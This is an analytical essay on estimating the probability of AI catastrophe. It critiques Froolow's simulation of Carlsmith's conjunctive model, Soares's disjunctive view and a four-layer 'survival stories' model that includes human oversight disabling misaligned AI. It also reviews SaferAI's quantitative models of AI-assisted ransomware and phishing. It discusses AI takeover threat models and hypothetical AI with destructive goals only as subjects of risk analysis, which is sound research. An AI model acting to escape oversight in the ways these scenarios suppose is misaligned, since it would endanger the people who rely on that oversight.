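In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Froolow lists three shared features that led him to expect AI risk to behave like the Fermi paradox. Both estimates multiply conditional probabilities, the uncertainty about those probabilities can span orders of magnitude, and one possible outcome is enormously different from all the others. The list omits the feature that made uncertainty matter so much in the Drake case. Sandberg and colleagues used the product N, the expected number of civilizations, to calculate the chance of an empty galaxy, e^(−N), which is a curved function of N. In the AI model, the product is already the probability of catastrophe, p.

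Someone who is unsure of N or p has to average over the possible values:

$$P(\text{empty galaxy})=E\big[e^{-N}\big],\qquad P(\text{catastrophe})=E[p]$$

The chance of an empty galaxy is the average of e^(−N). By Jensen's inequality, this average is larger than e^(−E[N]) whenever N is uncertain, and it can be larger by dozens of orders of magnitude. The chance of a single catastrophe is the mean of p, so two people with the same mean should give the catastrophe the same probability, even if one person's distribution is much wider.

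*SSC Journal Club* illustrates the curved case with a coin flip that gives the galaxy either ten billion civilizations or none. The average is five billion, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 50%. A reader of Froolow's essay suggested a matching coin flip for AI, which sets the risk of extinction at either 3% or 33%. The overall chance of extinction is then 18%, the average of the two.

The same reader found a problem in Froolow's own results. In 7.6% of his simulations, the risk was above 35%. If there is a 7.6% chance that we live in such a world, those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the probability of catastrophe, which is more than the headline figure of 1.6%.

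### From one star to a galaxy

In the toy model with nine uncertain factors, the probability of a civilization for one given star is the product of the nine factors. The mean of that product is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion, and point estimates give the same answer. The two methods give different answers only for questions about many stars.

| Stars considered | Expected civilizations | Chance of at least one, point estimates | Chance of at least one, distributions |
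|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000000001 | one in a billion | one in a billion |
| 1 million | 0.001 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 100 million | 0.1 | 9.5% | 6.7% |
| 1 billion | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| 10 billion | 10 | 99.995% | 55% |
| 100 billion | 100 | practically 100% | 79% |

With few stars, the chance of at least one civilization almost equals the expected number of civilizations, so the relationship is nearly linear and spread has little effect. With many stars, the chance in the high draws cannot rise above 1, so those draws no longer compensate for the low ones.

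This effect also requires all the stars to share the same nine unknown numbers. If the factors took new random values at every star, each star would have an independent one-in-a-billion chance, and the chance of an empty galaxy would again be 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. The uncertainty matters because it concerns facts common to the whole galaxy, such as how easily chemistry produces life.

### Probabilities of probabilities

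Froolow's critic objected more generally to leaving a distribution over probabilities as it stands. Someone who gives 40% to the claim that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, and 60% to the claim that the chance is 45%, thereby gives the candidate a 55% chance. Probabilities of probabilities can be a useful intermediate step, but for a single event they collapse into one number. If W stands for the unknown state of the world and A for the event, the rule is

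$$P(A)=\sum_w P(W=w)\,P(A\mid W=w)=E\big[P(A\mid W)\big]$$

*The Random Conditional Distribution for Higher-Order Probabilistic Inference* (2019) describes higher-order probabilities in this way, as conditional expectations that follow from the original model.

The two levels of probability can still be combined into one even if the lower is a physical tendency and the upper is somebody's belief about it. Kyburg (2013), in *Higher Order Probabilities*, considers this case with a die that may be loaded. Each way of loading it gives a long-run frequency for every face, and a gambler has degrees of belief about the loading. A bet on the tenth roll depends on that roll, not on the long run, so the gambler still has to weight each frequency by its probability and add up the results. Someone who thinks AI risk has a true value that nobody knows has to do the same.

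Pearl (2013), in *Do We Need Higher-Order Probabilities and, If So, What Do They Mean?*, compares an ordinary coin with one made in a dishonest gambler's basement. The suspect coin has an 80% chance of being fair, a 10% chance of landing heads 60% of the time, and a 10% chance of landing heads 40% of the time. Both coins have a 50% chance of heads on the next toss, so a person's bet on that toss wouldn't reveal which coin they had in mind. But ten heads in a row would raise the chance of heads to 54% for the suspect coin and leave it at about 50% for the ordinary one. On this view, the spread of possible values for a probability measures how far that probability would move if we learned more.

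Averaging over uncertainty about a risk can give a probability that seems far too high. Suppose someone has no idea how large a risk is and spreads their belief evenly over the 100 orders of magnitude below 1. The median is 10⁻⁵⁰, but the mean is 1/(100 ln 10), or about one in 230. About 90% of that mean comes from the 1% chance they have assigned to the risk being between 10% and 100%. If one in 230 seems absurd to them, they should reconsider that 1% rather than blame the averaging.

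### When the levels can be kept apart

Another reader replied that probabilities of probabilities make sense if we specify what each level describes. For example, the upper level could be how hard it is to align AI, and the lower level how well people then respond. Suppose there is a 50% chance that alignment is easy and the risk is 1%, and a 50% chance that it is hard and the risk is 99%. The probability of catastrophe is then 50%, the same as if we knew the risk to be 50%, but the value of working on the problem may be very different.

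If the chance of success follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increases, a little extra effort lowers the risk, p, in proportion to p(1−p). This is 0.25 when the risk is 50%, but only 0.0099 when it is 1% or 99%. Extra effort would therefore achieve about 25 times less if the risk were equally likely to be 1% or 99% than if it were 50%. If the two possible risks were 27% and 73% instead, the benefit would be only about a fifth lower than at 50%.

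So the reply holds when some fact separates the worlds and the decision depends on that fact. In Froolow's house example, the fact is who did the wiring. Even there, the chance of a fire this year stays at 10% until the owner finds out who did it.

Without such a fact, the spread can be almost anything. Pearl cites a warning by the statistician Bruno de Finetti that a clever choice of contingencies can produce any distribution while leaving the overall probability unchanged. One of Froolow's readers gave an example with urns, in which the overall chance of drawing a dangerous ball is 10%:

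| Possible risks after choosing an urn | Chance of each |
|---|---|
| 9.9% or 10.1% | 50%, 50% |
| 1% or 19% | 50%, 50% |
| 0.1% or 99.1% | 90%, 10% |

We could go further and sort worlds by whether the catastrophe happens. If its overall probability is 10%, then 90% of worlds have no risk, and anyone who puts the risk below 50% could say that we probably live in a safe world. Pearl rules this out by excluding an event's consequences from the contingencies. For example, if a hidden bell will ring only when a coin lands heads, the bell is no reason to be less sure that the chance of heads is 50%.

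Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, call uncertainty epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with more data or a better model, and aleatory if not. The classification therefore depends on the modeller's judgement and can change as people find new ways to investigate.

It is hard to tell where Froolow's survey draws the line between chance and uncertainty about which world we are in. Suppose two respondents both answer 50%. One thinks our survival depends on something like a coin toss in 2040, while the other thinks alignment is either very easy or nearly hopeless and can't tell which. Their distributions over possible worlds are very different, but the survey records the same answer for both, so the simulation treats them identically. The range of simulated risks therefore can't be read directly as a range of worlds.

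A real split between worlds may still be within human control. Suppose a quarter of experts think alignment will be easy and three-quarters think it will be nearly impossible. They may disagree about a fixed technical fact, or about whether only well-resourced companies with safety teams will be able to build AGI. In the second case, work on who can build AGI could move us from one world to the other, and a funder who treated the split as fixed would miss that opportunity.

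### How little of the survey result comes from uncertainty

Froolow's estimate falls from 18.7% to 1.6% in three steps, only one of which introduces a distribution.

| Calculation | Result | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean of odds at each step, then multiply | 18.7% | |
| Ordinary mean at each step, then multiply | 9.74% | A different average at each step |
| Multiply randomly drawn answers, then take the ordinary mean | 9.65% | Distributions replace single numbers |
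| Multiply randomly drawn answers, then take the geometric mean of odds | 1.6% | A different average at the end |

Changing the average used at each step nearly halves the estimate, and changing the one used at the end divides it by six. Replacing single numbers with distributions lowers the estimate by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

Froolow confirmed this in the last comments below the essay. Asked how the 18.7% could be so much higher than the 1.6%, he said he had changed his method of averaging partway through. He explained that other people, including Carlsmith, implicitly multiplied single estimates in this way, and that he wanted to highlight the discrepancy. But Carlsmith multiplied his own six probabilities without averaging across people, so the discrepancy is not evidence that his 5% was too high.

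### Many trials that share one unknown risk

The Drake effect does apply to AI when we ask whether something happens at least once in many trials. Suppose companies deploy 100 systems, each with an independent 1% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

Now suppose that the risk is either 0 or 2%, with equal chance, and is the same for all 100 systems. Each deployment still has a 1% chance of catastrophe on average. But there is a 50% chance that nothing can go wrong, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is half of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 43%. In general, for n trials that share an unknown risk p,

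$$P(\text{at least one})=1-E\big[(1-p)^n\big]$$

With one trial, the chance that the event happens is E[p]. With many trials and a small p, the chance that it never happens, (1−p)ⁿ, is close to e^(−np), which is the formula for an empty galaxy with np in place of N.

| Deployments | Risk known to be 1% | Shared risk of 0 or 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.1% |
| 100 | 63% | 43% |
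| 1,000 | 99.996% | 50% |

Froolow's house has the same property. The owner plans to stay for about five years, and a fire risk of 10% a year would give a 41% chance of at least one fire in that time. But if the 10% is an average of 50% for Smith's houses and 1% for the rest, there is an 18% chance that Smith did the wiring. The five-year chance of a fire is then only 22%, because the fires are concentrated in Smith's houses. A fire in the first year would raise the chance that Smith did the wiring to 92%.

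The choice of event therefore affects whether uncertainty matters. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that harm from an AI system can be improbable in any one interaction but probable over a year, because the chances accumulate across users and time. If all interactions share the same uncertain risk, the probability of harm in one interaction is the mean of that risk, but the probability of harm over a year is lower than it would be if the risk were known to equal its mean.

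Differences between trials don't have this effect by themselves. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) calculates the chance that a deployed model produces a harmful behaviour at least once in n queries, when each query has its own probability of triggering it. If those probabilities are independent draws from a known distribution, the result is the same as if every query had the mean probability. An error in the forecast of the distribution would have this effect, because it would affect all the queries together.

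A single risk that lasts over time can act like many separate trials. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models the loss of control over AI as a hazard, the chance per month that it happens if it has not happened yet. A cumulative hazard of H gives a probability of 1 − e^(−H), so a hazard of 0.01 a month gives 11% over a year. A probability of 75%, which the paper cites from an example by the AI Futures Project, corresponds to an H of 1.39. If H were equally likely to be 0 or 2.77, its mean would be the same but the probability would fall to 47%. This adjustment makes sense only if the 75% comes from a known hazard. If the 75% is someone's overall judgment, it already includes their uncertainty about H, and the adjustment would count that uncertainty twice.

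The gap can become very large over long periods. *A nuclear war forecast is not a coin flip* discusses years that share one unknown annual risk of nuclear war. For a simple case, suppose a constant hazard has an exponential distribution with mean k. The chance of surviving for a time t is then

$$\int_0^\infty \frac{1}{k}\,e^{-\lambda/k}\,e^{-\lambda t}\,d\lambda=\frac{1}{1+kt}$$

*A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders* attributes this result to Sozou, who used it to explain how people and animals should value rewards that they might lose while waiting. If the hazard is uncertain with a mean of 1% a year, the chance of surviving a century is 50%, compared with 37% if the hazard is known to be 1%. For a thousand years, the chances are 9% and 0.005%. High hazards usually cause disaster early, so long survival is evidence that the hazard is low. After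 a century without a disaster, the estimated hazard falls to 0.5% a year.

Carlsmith's probabilities already cover the whole period to 2070, so someone who judges each of his steps directly doesn't need to adjust the probabilities further. Repeated trials matter if that person calculates a step's probability from a risk per system, or if the whole chain can happen more than once. *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* acknowledges that its model assumes only one AGI, although containing one system might not mean containing the next. If 100 systems go through the earlier chain of six steps, each at 0.9 or 0.1, with the same unknown probabilities, the chance of at least one catastrophe is 25%. It would be 79% if every system had a known risk of 1.6%. Uncertainty lowers the total considerably, but 25% is still far higher than the 1.6% risk from one system.

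## How the form of the argument decides which way uncertainty pushes

Froolow found that most possible worlds are low-risk, but this depends on the form of Carlsmith's argument, in which catastrophe occurs only if every step happens. Suppose instead that survival requires six things to go right, and that the probability of each is equally likely to be 0.9 or 0.1, as in the earlier six-step example. The arithmetic is the same, but the product is now the chance of survival.

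| | Catastrophe needs all six steps | Survival needs all six steps |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk | 1.6% | 98.4% |
| Median risk | 0.073% | 99.9% |
| Combinations with a risk below 1% | 57 of 64 | none |
| Combinations with a risk above 99% | none | 57 of 64 |
| Mean risk if all six steps move together | 26.6% | 73.4% |

With independent steps, most worlds are nearly safe in the column where catastrophe needs every step, and nearly hopeless in the other. Moving the two possible values further apart lowers the median risk in the first column and raises it in the second. These results don't depend on any fact about AI, so a majority of low-risk worlds is evidence that AI is safe only if catastrophe really does need every step.

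The arguments in the two columns rest on different assumptions about the world, so rephrasing one does not turn it into the other. If catastrophe requires six steps, survival requires only that one of them fail, and the two probabilities still add up to 1. The second column instead assumes that several separate things must all go right for survival.

### Soares on the many routes to catastrophe

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI risk non-profit, makes roughly that claim. In a 2022 essay he put the chance of an AI catastrophe within our lifetimes above 90%. He thinks humanity survives only if there is a workable way to use AI to end the danger, researchers solve alignment in time, and the organization that builds the AI can tell real solutions from fake ones. Each of these has further requirements, and failing at one could be enough to cause catastrophe. *Conjunctive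 vs. disjunctive risk models*, a page on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls this model disjunctive because any of several conditions can cause the catastrophe, and calls Carlsmith's conjunctive.

Soares (2021), in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, had already objected that Carlsmith's method tends to give answers that are much too low. People who want to seem reasonably uncertain choose probabilities not far from 50%. Whatever the subject, this habit pushes the product towards 1/64, or about 1.6%, with six steps and towards 1/8, or 12.5%, with three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between these figures. If any one of six events were enough to cause the outcome, the same habit would push the answer towards 63/64, or about 98.4%.

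Soares's quick estimates for a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument multiplied to 77%, while his estimates for the six-step version multiplied to 69%. He suspected that both figures were too low.

He calls the mistake the multi-stage fallacy. Part of it is not raising the later probabilities enough. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that all six probabilities are 0.9 or that all six are 0.1. They should give the first step 50%. If it happens, 0.9 becomes much more likely, so they should give the second step 82%, the third 89%, and the rest about 90%. These multiply to 26.6%, whereas using 50% for all six steps gives 1.6%.

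The same correction applies to a chain of things that must go right. Soares acknowledges that his conditions are correlated through humanity's general competence. A civilization that handled one problem well would probably handle the others well. However many problems he lists, his estimate of survival can't fall below the chance that he has misjudged that competence. In the table, making the steps move together raises the chance of survival from 1.6% to 26.6%.

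Carlsmith's report also restates his argument in terms of survival. Soares points out that this version only negates the original steps, so its 95% chance of survival is equivalent to the original 5% chance of catastrophe. A real test would break survival into a series of conditions that must all hold. As an illustration, he supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a research culture that takes alignment seriously and competently. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, which he says are not his own, gives a 22.5% chance of survival.

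Carlsmith replied that some arguments really are conjunctive, and that nobody should answer "50%" when asked about the steps by which a person wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning while a shark eats them. He also doubted that survival strictly requires all three of Soares's conditions, since a mediocre research community might still solve an easy problem. If humanity had a 20% chance of surviving when at least one condition failed, its overall chance would be 38% instead of 22.5%.

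But Carlsmith's steps may not all be necessary either. One of Froolow's readers argued that people would build dangerous AI out of scientific curiosity, even without strong incentives, and that someone would deploy a badly designed system even if alignment were easy. Carlsmith accepts that his steps could leave out such cases, but he doubts that these cases account for most of the danger. Leaving them out makes his risk estimate too low, just as treating every failed condition as fatal makes a survival chain's risk estimate too high.

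### Whether anyone had written a model to run

Several readers told Froolow that he had picked an unusually conjunctive model. He replied that Soares and others had made strong philosophical arguments for many routes to catastrophe, but that none of them had set out a structure with probabilities that he could simulate. In his view, people who think his model is wrong should publish their own instead of calling conjunctive models biased.

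This explains why Froolow used Carlsmith's model, but it doesn't show that the model has the right form. One reader wondered whether people who see many routes to catastrophe tend not to write out every step with a number. If so, Froolow's search would have favoured models built as a chain of steps.

The same reader suggested building several models, giving each a weight and averaging the results. A model with a different form can dominate the mean even if its weight is small. In the six-step example, a 10% chance that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires all six steps raises the mean risk from 1.6% to about 11%, although the median stays at 0.073%.

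### A chain with four steps

Froolow did test one change to the structure, because some of Carlsmith's steps might be too closely linked to count separately. Any AGI that people use for real tasks might get the chance to do great damage, and permanent loss of power might always be an existential catastrophe. He combined steps to make the four-step chain mentioned earlier, which gave somewhat fewer very low estimates but about the same geometric mean of odds.

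Merging steps made the lowest estimates rarer, because it was no longer possible to draw six low answers in a row, which had produced totals as small as one in a million. But the merged steps contained more low answers than the separate ones had, because anyone who gave a low answer to either part now had a low answer for the whole.

The arithmetic nearly guarantees that merging two steps of Carlsmith's model will barely change the geometric mean of odds, though Froolow took its stability as a sign that the result didn't depend on the model's details. Merging means multiplying each person's answers to the two steps before the random draw. This leaves the plain geometric mean unchanged, apart from the effect of missing answers, because that mean doesn't depend on how the steps are related. The geometric mean of odds stays close to the plain one because most of the totals are small. The ordinary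 mean could have moved, because merging keeps some of each person's answers together.

The four-step version still assumes that catastrophe requires every step to happen. It tests how much the number of steps matters but doesn't address whether catastrophe could happen another way.

### The race between catastrophe and alignment

Froolow went further in a second essay, *The Race to the End of Humanity*, which he entered in Open Philanthropy's AI Worldview contest. He had come to think that the field spent too much effort refining probabilities and too little questioning the structure of the models that used them. His example was time. Carlsmith's model gives the chance that AI gets through every step to catastrophe, but the outcome depends on whether it does so before something else happens.

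He compared this to a race between three events: a catastrophe caused by out-of-control AI, a solution to alignment complete enough to remove that danger, and some other disaster, such as a pandemic, a lasting totalitarian regime, or the deliberate misuse of AI. Each run of the simulation draws dates at random from the answers to his 2022 survey and records which event comes first. To show that any change came from the structure, he fixed the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps at its mean.

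The risk from out-of-control AI fell from 9.8% to 6.7%, a drop of about a third. Replacing single numbers with distributions in the first essay had changed the mean much less.

The spread of dates matters here because the result depends on whether alignment or catastrophe comes first. The median answers put catastrophe between 2054 and 2057 and alignment in 2060, so in a model that used only the medians, alignment would always come too late. Yet about 20% of the respondents expected alignment to come first. When Froolow moved the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070, the risk roughly halved, because researchers had longer to solve alignment.

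The drop of a third is a rough figure. Froolow treats alignment as a single event that removes all the danger, which he admits is probably unrealistic. Drawing the dates at random can pair one person's early date for alignment with another's late date for catastrophe, although the two people may imagine very different technologies. Some of the risk also moved to other disasters, so humanity's chance of a good outcome rose by less than AI risk fell.

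The change was bound to lower the risk, because adding rivals to a race reduces the original runner's chance of winning. A different structural change, such as requiring humanity to win the race again for each new AGI, would have raised the risk.

### Four layers of protection

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from the opposite default. They begin with an argument that AI will become extremely powerful and then destroy humanity, and ask what could prevent this. They find four possibilities:

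- a technical plateau, in which scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough
- a cultural plateau, in which humanity bans the research
- alignment, in which powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity
- oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that does have destructive goals

They picture these as layers of Swiss cheese. Each has holes, but a disaster has to pass through all four. If T, C, A and O stand for the success of each layer in the order above, and ¬ means that a layer fails, the probability of doom is

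$$P(\text{doom})=P(\neg T)\,P(\neg C\mid\neg T)\,P(\neg A\mid\neg T,\neg C)\,P(\neg O\mid\neg T,\neg C,\neg A)$$

Vredenburgh (2025), in *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle*, describes this approach as reversing the usual reasoning. Cappelen and colleagues want sceptics to explain how humanity will survive, rather than dismiss each story of destruction as speculative, which is easier. They argue that anyone who rules out a significant risk must be unreasonably confident in these layers of protection.

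The formula is nevertheless a conjunctive chain, like Carlsmith's. If each of the four layers has a 50% chance of failing, the probability of doom is 6.25%. If each layer's chance of failing is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the others, the mean probability of doom is still 6.25%, but the median is 0.81%. So an argument that begins by assuming destruction can still imply that most possible worlds are low-risk.

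Possibilities that nobody has listed count as safe in Carlsmith's model and as fatal in the model of Cappelen and colleagues. Carlsmith's model therefore underestimates the risk if it omits a route to catastrophe, and the other overestimates it if it omits a route to survival. Dung's *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* gives an example of an omitted route to survival, a world with many superhuman AI systems where the aligned ones might keep the others in check. Dung suggests using the two kinds of model together, with Carlsmith's kind as a lower bound on the risk and the other as an upper bound.

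In their reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues agree that their method gives an upper bound, and they are willing to add Dung's example as a fifth story. They doubt that the overestimate is large, because they think their list covers most plausible ways to survive. The bounds are also hard to compare. Carlsmith's original estimate runs to 2070, while the four layers have to hold for a few thousand years, and Cappelen and colleagues count a drastic fall in population or a loss of human autonomy as doom, as well as extinction.

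### Grossi on indifference and uncertainty

In *What are the odds?*, a commentary on the four-layer model, Grossi (2025) asks what someone should conclude if they have no idea whether any layer will work. Giving each layer a 50% chance of working produces the 6.25% above, but he argues that this figure is too low because the layers overlap.

Grossi's example is oversight. The best way to control powerful AI may be to use other AI, which works only if that AI is aligned. He therefore divides oversight into methods that depend on aligned AI and methods that don't, and treats the two as equally likely. Once alignment has failed, only the second kind is left, so he cuts the chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25%. The probability of doom rises to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. He then adds a third kind of oversight, banning the research, which is ruled out once a ban has failed. This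 lowers the chance of successful oversight to 17% and raises the probability of doom to 10.4%.

This argument fails because it counts the same failures twice. In the formula, the 50% for oversight is already the chance that oversight works after the earlier layers have failed, and Grossi quotes Cappelen and colleagues saying so. The 50% therefore already accounts for the loss of oversight methods that need aligned AI or a successful ban.

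His figures also conflict. He assumes that aligned AI would always provide oversight, so if alignment has a 50% chance, oversight through aligned AI must too, but his equal split gives it only 25%.

The example is still a useful warning about how people choose their numbers. Someone asked how likely oversight is to work may picture aligned AI doing the overseeing and forget that the question assumes alignment has failed. Their answer would then be too high, and the estimated risk too low. But this is a mistake in applying the formula, and a person who is indifferent about the conditional question can keep the 50%.

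Grossi next considers survival stories that nobody has thought of. Adding a fifth layer to represent all of them, with a 50% chance of working, halves the probability of doom to 3.1%. If that layer contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the probability falls to 0.39%. The same professed ignorance has now led to answers ranging from 0.39% to 10.4%. Grossi concludes that the unknown stories can't be given a sensible probability, or even a range, and that doom overall probably can't be either.

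The calculation shows that indifference can't determine the answer, because the result depends on how finely someone divides the possibilities. Guarro's system with two components had the same problem. But dividing a layer doesn't force anyone to change its total. Someone who gives the unknown stories together a 50% chance of failing can keep that figure after learning that there are four of them, by giving each about an 84% chance of failing if the previous ones have failed. And if the probabilities for the four known layers are right, the unknown stories can only lower the overall probability, so 6.25% remains a ceiling. The ceiling holds even if unknown stories interact with the known layers, as Grossi worries they might, because the fifth probability is conditional on all four having failed.

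Grossi draws a broader lesson from this, using a distinction that goes back to the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes between risk, where people know the odds, and uncertainty, where the odds are unknown or don't exist. He wants to keep the two apart because a figure such as 6.25% covers only the risk that the model describes. That is a good reason to state which possibilities a figure covers, but it doesn't show that nobody can assign a probability to the rest. Grossi himself calls the distinction philosophically dubious, since uncertainty is plainly a kind of risk.

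His other kind of uncertainty concerns the consequences of our own actions. For example, an accident might persuade governments to attempt a ban, and funding for AI research might disappear. If powerful AI arrived anyway, more slowly and mostly by improving itself, people would have to control it with outdated methods, so the attempted ban would have weakened oversight. Grossi sees a parallel in nuclear power, where the reaction to accidents may have slowed work on safer reactors and left older ones running.

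The four-layer formula can account for this effect when the aim is only to estimate the total risk. Suppose oversight has a 30% chance of working after a failed attempt at a ban and a 50% chance if nobody attempts one. Someone who thinks these two situations are equally likely, given that there is no ban and the other layers have failed, can enter 40% for oversight. But a government deciding whether to attempt a ban needs both figures, along with the chance that the ban would succeed.

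## Simulated risk models for AI-assisted cybercrime

The reactor engineers' methods are easier to apply to AI-assisted cybercrime than to an AI takeover, because criminals attack computer systems every day and victims, police forces and security companies publish some figures. The research organization SaferAI published the most developed attempt to apply them so far in December 2025. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett et al., 2025) describes the method, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks et al., 2025) applies it to nine kinds of attack.

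### From attempts to dollars

Each model estimates the expected damage per year from one kind of attack:

$$\text{annual risk}=\text{actors}\times\text{attempts per actor}\times P(\text{every step succeeds})\times\text{damage per success}$$

The third factor is a conjunctive chain, meaning that an attack fails if any step fails. Experts therefore only have to estimate each step's chance of success assuming the earlier ones succeeded. A ten-step attack requires ten such probabilities, but it would require 1,023 if each step could affect all the later ones whether it succeeded or failed.

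The nine scenarios range from phishing by amateurs to espionage by leading states. One covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. In the baseline, where AI gives attackers no real help, ten groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim about $0.8 million. That comes to 128 successful attacks and $102 million of damage a year. The 6.4% is the product of the probabilities of success at nine steps, whose most likely values range from 50% to 90%.

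Murray and colleagues checked these figures against reported ransoms. Scaling the ten groups' income up to cover everyone in the same business gives about $600 million a year, reasonably close to one estimate of $813 million worldwide in 2024. In another test, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a model and sent it to an expert reviewer, warning that some values might be false. The reviewer objected to all three.

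To model the effect of AI, experts estimate the same factors again for attackers who have unrestricted use of a system with a given ability. They judge that ability by the hardest task the system can solve in one of two test sets, Cybench, which contains 40 security puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws. The results cover the baseline and two levels of AI. At the "state of the art" level, AI solves 55% of Cybench and 12.5% of BountyBench, as the best systems did in October 2025, more than a year ago. At the "saturated" level, it solves the hardest tasks in both.

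### Turning a range into a distribution

For each factor, an expert gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a confidence between 50% and 100% that the true value lies in the range. Nine cybersecurity experts did this for the ransomware scenario, discussed their answers in a workshop, and then gave a second set. With ten factors and five levels of AI ability, each expert had to make 50 estimates per round.

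Murray and colleagues treat the best guess as the mode, the peak of the expert's distribution, because research on elicitation suggests that people tend to report the value they find most likely. They then fit a curve to the peak and the range. For probabilities they use the Beta distribution, which runs from 0 to 1 and has two adjustable parameters, α and β:

$$f(x)\propto x^{\alpha-1}(1-x)^{\beta-1},\qquad \text{mode}=\frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha+\beta-2},\qquad \text{mean}=\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}$$

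The formula for the mode applies when α and β are both above 1. One step in the ransomware baseline has a most likely value of 70%, a 5th percentile of 25% and a 95th percentile of 90%. A Beta distribution with α = 3 and β = 2 fits this closely. It peaks at 67%, with 90% of its probability between 25% and 90%. Its mean is lower, at 60%, because the range extends much further below the peak than above it.

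Numbers of attackers and dollar amounts have no natural upper limit, so for these the models use the PERT distribution, a stretched Beta distribution with a minimum a, a mode m and a maximum b. Its mean is

$$\mu=\frac{a+4m+b}{6}$$

The fitting procedure chooses a and b to match the expert's range. For example, the most likely cost of recovering from a ransomware attack is $0.65 million, with a 5th percentile of $0.3 million and a 95th of $1.5 million. A PERT distribution from about $0.14 million to $2.2 million fits these figures, and its mean is $0.83 million, more than a quarter higher than the most likely cost.

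Multiplying best guesses therefore tends to overstate the chance that a long chain of steps succeeds, because the ranges for the least certain steps mostly extend downwards. It tends to understate quantities whose ranges extend upwards. Murray and colleagues say it is statistically unsound to multiply modes directly, because the result is not generally the mode, mean or median of the resulting distribution.

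### Drawing one expert at a time

In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and draws every factor from that expert's distributions. This avoids the problem in Froolow's survey, which randomly combined answers from different people.

Suppose one expert thinks AI changes none of the four factors, while another thinks it doubles all of them. Their risk estimates are 1 and 16 times the baseline, which average 8.5. If a simulation picks an expert at random separately for each factor, the average falls to 1.5⁴, or about 5.1. Using the same expert for all four factors in each run keeps the average at 8.5.

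The method preserves links between factors only when they show up as disagreement between experts, because it draws the factors independently within each expert's answers. If a single expert thought that AI was equally likely to change nothing or to double every factor, the simulation would give 5.1 instead of 8.5. Such doubt is plausible because nobody knows how well benchmark success carries over to real attacks, and a mistake about that would affect every factor.

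Because the simulation draws each expert's factors independently, the overall mean is simply the average, across experts, of the product of their mean values.

### Results for the nine scenarios

The human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one scenario, because a full round of estimates takes weeks or months. For the results across nine scenarios, Murray and colleagues had Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented security experts, and a human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

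Mean risk was higher with state-of-the-art AI than in the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, and rose most for phishing by amateurs. Saturated AI raised mean risk further. More skilled attackers did not consistently gain more or less than others.

The two exceptions were espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, where state-of-the-art AI lowered the mean. The AI panel reasoned that current tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. But part of the fall came from the panel's ranges, which were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's. Such a change lowers the mean of a skewed quantity even if the best guess stays the same. In the recovery-cost example, a symmetrical range around $0.65 million would cut the mean by 22%. Changing three quantities in this way would roughly halve the estimated risk.

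The table shows the AI panel's results for ransomware attacks on smaller businesses. The first row is the product of the factors' most likely values, and the other rows come from 100,000 simulated draws.

| Annual damage | Baseline | State-of-the-art AI | Saturated AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product of most likely values | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |
| Simulation, 5th percentile | | $9 million | $30 million |
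| Simulation, most likely value | | $103 million | $196 million |
| Simulation, 95th percentile | | $1.7 billion | $2.9 billion |

State-of-the-art AI multiplies the damage by 2.5 when the estimates with and without it use the same method. The baseline of $102 million and the simulated $103 million with AI don't show this increase because the first is a product of modes and the second is the mode of a simulated product. The gap between the methods comes mainly from the chain of nine steps. With state-of-the-art AI, the most likely values of the steps multiply to an 11% chance of success, whereas the most likely chance of success in the simulation is 1.6%.

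The estimated effect of further AI progress also depends on which summary statistic is used. Between the two levels of AI, damage rises by a factor of 3.4 at the 5th percentile, 1.9 at the mode and 1.7 at the 95th percentile.

### Why the headline figures are means

Murray and colleagues report the mean risk at each level of AI as a multiple of the mean baseline risk, with bars showing the middle half of the distribution. They define risk as expected annual harm and think regulators could agree more easily on limits to expected harm than on limits to what AI can do. The mean also reflects rare, severe outcomes, at least in principle. The bars omit uncertainty about the baseline because every result is divided by the same baseline mean.

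In the human experts' results, more than three-quarters of the draws fall below the mean, much as in reactor studies. If the distribution were lognormal, a mean this high would be at least 2.5 times the median.

### How the spread grows with capability

In nearly all scenarios, the variance of the estimated risk grows as AI becomes more capable. Some of this growth is automatic, because doubling every possible value also doubles the distance between the values. In the ransomware table, the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles widens from $1.7 billion to $2.9 billion. But the ratio of the 95th percentile to the 5th falls from about 200 to 96, so the AI panel's estimates become more certain on a logarithmic scale.

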